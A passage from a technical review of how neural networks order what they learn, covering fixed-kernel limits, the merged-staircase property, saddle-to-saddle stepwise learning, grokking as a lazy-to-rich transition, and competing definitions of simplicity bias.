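The network then first learns the components whose eigenvalues have been largest on average. Suppose the smaller eigenvalue in the two-input example rises from 0.01 to 0.1 at t = 3. The slow component then falls to 5% at about t = 33 instead of t = 300, but it still comes second, so the initial kernel predicts the order correctly but the times badly. Karkada and colleagues found this pattern when they trained feature-learning networks on single polynomials, and Kalvankar's results at low frequencies are similar.

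If the eigenvectors rotate slowly, one can divide training into short periods and apply the theory with a new kernel in each. This works best after the first few epochs, when the kernel changes slowly. Before that, the kernel changes so fast that it would have to be recomputed at almost every step.

The objection to this defence is that the later kernels can be obtained only by training the network. A kernel that has adapted to a target will have leading eigenvectors that resemble that target. In the extreme case, training could turn the kernel matrix into a multiple of yyᵀ, so that the label vector y would be the only component learned quickly. Saying that the network quickly learns the leading eigenvector of its kernel would then be true but uninformative, unless we could also explain why the kernel changed in that way.

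The objection is strong for kernels measured only at the end of training, as in the work on modular addition, but weaker for a kernel measured partway through that correctly predicts what happens next. Fort and colleagues tested this kind of prediction for final error. To test it for the order of learning, one could compute the eigenfunctions after, say, five epochs, predict when the network will learn each remaining component, and compare the predictions with the rest of the training run.

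## Functions that trained networks learn in a different order

The eigenvalues of a fixed kernel do not depend on the labels, so a component has the same learning speed in every target that contains it. This is not true of networks that learn features, because the part of a target they have already learned changes how fast they learn the rest.

### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on what kernels can learn from inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of examples lies between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹, no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can do better on new inputs than the best polynomial of degree l. Learning a component of degree k therefore takes about dᵏ examples. The result covers the infinite-width tangent kernels of fully connected networks of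 any depth. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), the choice among such kernels makes hardly any qualitative difference in high dimensions.

This limit follows from the rule of Simon and colleagues that the learnabilities add up to at most the number of examples. The sphere in 100 dimensions has 171,600 independent harmonics of degree 3, which by symmetry all have the same learnability. With 10,000 examples, a kernel can therefore recover at most 10,000/171,600, or about 6%, of a cubic component, whatever the activation function or depth.

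Ghorbani and colleagues also tried to fit the cubic function Σᵢ (xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ) in 30 and 50 dimensions. Linearised networks of finite width, in which only the hidden weights train, did no better than a constant prediction. A network did much better when the researchers pointed each hidden weight vector along a coordinate axis and fitted only the output weights, but they had to know the target to choose those directions. The hard part is therefore finding the right features, which a network might do during training if its hidden weights can move far enough.

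The limit also depends on the kernel's symmetry. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid this dependence on dimension if the target is local, meaning that it depends on small patches of the input. These networks' kernels are not rotation-invariant, because they treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones.

### One cubic term in two targets

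Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets on the Boolean cube, where each of the d input entries is +1 or −1:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The learner does not know in advance which three of the d entries matter. With a fixed kernel, the components of the error decay independently, so the error in x₁x₂x₃ shrinks at the same rate for both targets. Abbe and colleagues prove that any method with fixed features, including kernels without rotation symmetry, needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either target if it must work for every choice of the three entries.

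A network that learns features treats the two targets very differently. To see why, follow one hidden unit, σ(w·x), early in training, when the network's output is still negligible. With a suitable step size and an output weight of 1, gradient descent changes the unit's i-th weight at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = E[y · σ′(w·x) · xᵢ],

where y is the target and E averages over the inputs. Suppose the weights start at zero and the first three derivatives of σ at zero are all 1. For small weights, σ′(w·x) is then about 1 + w·x + ½(w·x)². On the cube, the average of a product of entries is zero unless every entry in it appears an even number of times. For the second target, the leading terms are therefore

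dw₁/dt = 1, dw₂/dt = w₁ and dw₃/dt = w₁w₂.

The linear term x₁ makes w₁ grow. Once w₁ is positive, x₁x₂ makes w₂ grow, and the two weights together let the unit respond to x₁x₂x₃. The solution is w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8, so the weights reach 1 at about t = 1, 1.4 and 1.7.

For x₁x₂x₃ alone, the equations are dw₁/dt = w₂w₃ and likewise for w₂ and w₃. If all three weights start at zero, they stay there. In a real network, they start with a size of about 1/√d. If all three start at exactly this value, each follows dw/dt = w² and reaches 1 at t = √d − 1, which is 9 in 100 dimensions and 99 in 10,000. The approximation is crude once the weights are no longer small, but it shows that the delay grows with the dimension only when the lower terms are missing.

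The same equations can reverse the kernel's order. Take the target

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇.

A kernel whose eigenvalues fall with degree learns the cubic term x₅x₆x₇ before the quartic term x₁x₂x₃x₄. The feature-learning network learns the quartic term first, because w₄ grows as t⁸/128 (if the fourth derivative of σ is also 1) and reaches 1 at about t = 1.8, whereas w₅, w₆ and w₇ do not reach 1 until about t = 9 in 100 dimensions.

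### The merged-staircase property

Abbe and colleagues turn this mechanism into a general condition. Any function on the cube is a sum of products of entries. A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each contains at most one entry that has not appeared before. The functions x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ both have the property. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ introduces two new entries.

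The main theorems concern targets that depend on a fixed number P of entries while d grows. If the target lacks the property, the error of a network trained on a number of examples proportional to d stays above some positive constant. If the target has it, then for almost every choice of nonzero coefficients, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to reach any desired error with probability at least 9/10.

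The words "almost every" exclude targets with certain symmetries, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. This function stays the same if we swap x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. In the limit of large d, every hidden unit therefore has w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄ throughout training, and the network cannot distinguish x₁x₃ from x₂x₃.

The theorems require one hidden layer, small random initial weights, fresh examples at every step and a factor of 1/m in front of the output instead of 1/√m. The positive result for general targets also uses an unusual activation function, a polynomial of degree 2^(8P) near zero. For P = 3, the degree is about 17 million. For simple staircases such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, any sufficiently smooth activation function works if its value and first P derivatives at zero are nonzero.

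In the proof, the hidden weights train first, which builds a new kernel suited to the target. They then stay fixed while the output weights train. Kernel theory describes only this second phase, which is ordinary kernel learning with the new kernel. The error in this phase falls exponentially at a rate set by the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.

Abbe and colleagues also trained a network of 100 sigmoid units on a four-step staircase in 100 dimensions. The network learned the four products in order of degree, closely following the theory's curves. A kernel would also learn them in this order, so the order does not distinguish the two theories. They differ in how many examples and how much time they predict the higher-degree products will take.

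A follow-up, *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measures how far a target is from being a staircase by its leap, the largest number of new entries the network must discover at once. It conjectures that training time is about d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and about d to the power of the leap for larger ones, apart from logarithmic factors. The staircase above has leap 1 and x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3, so the conjecture implies that in 100 dimensions x₁x₂x₃ takes roughly 100 times as long to learn. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, under extra assumptions about how training is run.

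### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

The staircase theorems also use an infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit, in which the kernel changes. Each hidden unit is a point whose coordinates are its output weight a and its input weights w. With the factor 1/m, the network's output is the average of a · σ(w·x) over the m points. Multiplying the step size by m makes each point's speed independent of m. As m grows, the distribution of the points approaches a smooth probability distribution that evolves according to a deterministic equation.

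The tangent kernel is an average over the same distribution, so it changes when training changes the distribution. Infinite width removes the kernel's randomness in both limits, but the kernel stays constant during training only with the factor 1/√m, because the units' parameters then barely change.

Abbe and colleagues bound the gap between a finite network and this limit. The part due to finite width shrinks as √(log m/m), but the bound also contains a factor of exp(C·T⁷), where T is the training time and C is a constant. The bound is therefore useful only for short training times, although the match to the limit in their experiment was much better than the bound suggests.

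Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 how to scale each layer's initial weights and step sizes so that deep networks also learn features in their hidden layers at infinite width. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan then used dynamical mean-field theory to derive equations for how the kernels change. The kernel at any moment depends on the target and on what the network has learned so far, so there is no fixed list of fast and slow functions like the one the eigenvalues give on the circle. To find the order for a given target, one has to solve the equations.

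### Small initial weights and learning in steps

A linear network with one hidden layer is the simplest case in which the target determines the order. Suppose the two inputs x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the network has to output x₁ and 0.5·x₂. Let one hidden unit connect x₁ to the first output and another connect x₂ to the second. If a unit's input and output weights are both √p, it multiplies its input by p. For a target strength s, gradient descent gives

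dp/dt = 2p(s − p), and so p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p₀ − 1) · exp(−2st)),

where p₀ is the starting value. This is a sigmoid curve, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. With p₀ = 0.0001 for both units, the times are:

| Target strength s | 5% learned | 95% learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 11.5 |

The residual p − s decays at the rate 2p, the tangent kernel's current eigenvalue. Both eigenvalues start at 0.0002, so if the kernel stayed fixed, the network would learn the two components at the same speed and need until about t = 15,000. But the eigenvalues grow as the network learns, so it learns the stronger component first and finishes both more than a thousand times sooner.

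In a general linear network, the singular values of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs play the role of s. Each one measures how strongly one combination of inputs predicts one combination of outputs. Andrew Saxe and colleagues described this stepwise learning in deep linear networks in 2014. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) quantify how small initial weights separate the steps. When the weights along the first direction reach a size of about 1, those along the second are still only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is the initial size of the weights and s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. In the example, ε is 0.01 and s₂/s₁ is 0.5, so the weights along the second direction are about 0.1.

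Zhang and colleagues extend the explanation to other architectures. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some directions lead to a lower loss. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best fit. A wider network can compute the same function by setting the weights of its other units to zero, and its gradient there is usually zero too. So the best fit of a small network is typically a saddle for a larger one. The wider network stays near this saddle, and its loss plateaus, until one or a few more units become active and it moves to the next saddle.

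Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. This is why a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why it does not activate all its units at once:

- *Different directions grow at different speeds.* This happens in linear networks, where the singular values set the speeds and all units take part in each step.
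- *Different units grow at different speeds.* This happens when a unit's contribution is quadratic in its input weights, as in a simplified form of the attention layers in transformers. A rough model is dv/dt = v², where a small head start becomes decisive. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at 0.08.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the simplified attention model, because the largest starting values were then closer together, but had little effect in linear networks. Making the singular values equal removed all but the first plateau in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

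Large random initial weights generally prevent stepwise learning because they start the network far from any state in which it acts like a narrower one. Tanh networks probably do not generally learn in steps, even from small weights. The theory's analysis of training is partly heuristic and covers networks with one hidden layer. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks with small initial weights first escape the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so deeper layers are closer to rank one.

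In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large weights that already had the right number of active directions, though not the right ones. Its loss fell rapidly and exponentially even though the network learned features, so an exponential curve does not prove that the kernel stayed fixed. The nearly straight logarithmic error curves of Cao and colleagues are therefore weaker support for the kernel theory, although there is a separate reason to expect such curves in very wide networks, because their weights move little.

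### Grokking as a late exit from the kernel regime

In grokking, the delayed generalisation described earlier, a network seems to follow the kernel's order first and abandon it later. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, reproduced the delay in a model simple enough to analyse. The network is

f(x) = (c/m) · Σⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), with φ(u) = u + (ε/2) · u²,

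and the target is ½(β·x)², a quadratic function of a single direction β. The inputs are normally distributed with variance 1/d in each coordinate. Only the hidden weights train, and the factor c sets how lazy the training is.

Up to a constant factor, the initial tangent kernel is x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)². Its eigenvalues are 1/d for linear functions and 2ε²/d² for quadratic ones such as x₁x₂. (The paper prints 2ε/d², but its formula for the kernel gives 2ε²/d².) With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, the network initially learns linear functions 200 times as fast as quadratic ones.

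The target has no linear part, but on a limited number of examples, linear functions still match some of the labels by chance. The network therefore fits the examples with linear functions first, and its training error falls while its test error rises. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the hidden weights begin to align with β, the network's linear part shrinks, and the test error falls too. A fixed kernel would need on the order of d²/ε² examples to learn this target, whereas a feature-learning network can learn it from about d. Grokking is possible when the number of examples is between these two values. With too few examples, the network never generalises, and with very many, its training and test errors fall together.

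Kumar and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the two quantities it depends on. They varied c, dividing the step size by c² so that the outputs initially changed at the same speed in every run. Raising c made training lazier and lengthened the delay, and a small enough c removed it. They also varied how well the initial kernel suited the task, by using different eigenvectors of its matrix as the labels. Training and test error fell together for the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, while the network grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. An eigenvector's rank in the initial kernel therefore predicted whether the network would learn it immediately, late or not at all.

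Changing c also controlled the delay in a network trained on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. This is good evidence that laziness affects the delay in networks other than the simple model. It is weaker evidence that the transformer starts with something like kernel regression, because the transformer was trained with cross-entropy and an adaptive optimiser, to which the simple theory does not apply.

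Earlier explanations attributed grokking to shrinking weights. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without any penalty on the weights in the polynomial task and in a modular arithmetic task, and the weights grew overall. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* reports MNIST runs in which the total size of the weights rose, fell or stayed stable during grokking, depending on the optimiser. Large initial weights do encourage grokking, but Kumar and colleagues argue that they do so by making training lazy. *Position* (2025) concludes that starting with smaller weights or scaling up the target can avoid the delay, because the network then learns features from the beginning.

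Penalising large weights can still matter. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase, in which the network approaches the kernel's solution, followed by a slow drift to a solution that uses learned features. The penalty can trigger or speed up this drift, and without it the change tends to be later and less sharp. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

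Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the delay in generalisation to the data. If the low frequencies that dominate the training set do not predict the test answers, a network with spectral bias generalises only once it learns the higher frequencies. This explanation does not require the kernel to change. However, it makes it hard to explain why changing only the output scale removes the delay, unless that scale also changes the order in which the network learns frequencies.

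### What counts as simple

A defender of spectral bias could reply that most of these networks still learn simple functions before complex ones. Linear networks add one direction at a time, and staircase learners build high-degree products from low-degree ones. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that two-layer networks with small initial weights have a simplicity bias, without assuming any special structure in the data, but it does not identify the features they learn.

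These networks still prefer simple functions, but "simple" no longer means low frequency. Zhang and colleagues define a simple function as one the architecture can express with few hidden units. These units correspond to independent directions in linear networks, kinks in ReLU networks, filters in convolutional networks and heads in attention layers. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) instead ranks what networks learn by the complexity of the data statistics they use.

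A single ReLU unit shows how the definitions can conflict. On the circle, the function max(0, cos γ) contains a constant, a wave of frequency 1 and waves of every even frequency. The ReLU kernel with biases learns frequency 4 about 30 times as slowly as frequency 1. But suppose a feature-learning network has one active unit, which already points in the right direction and only has to grow in size. The network's output is then p · max(0, cos γ), with p rising from near 0 to 1. The relative error is 1 − p at every frequency, so the network learns all the frequencies at the same time. The wave cos 4γ has only one frequency, but a network needs several units to fit it even roughly.

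Most experiments with sums of sine waves cannot distinguish between these definitions. A ReLU network needs more kinks to fit a faster wave, so both definitions predict that it learns the slow waves first. A better test would use targets with few kinks and many frequencies.

Defining "simple" as whatever a network learns first would be circular. Counting units avoids this because the architecture determines the count before training begins. Predictions based on the count can therefore be wrong, as they probably would be for tanh networks.

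A preference for simple functions can also prevent a network from learning complex ones at all, rather than just delaying them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Once a network has fit the labels using the simple feature, almost no error is left from which it could learn the others.
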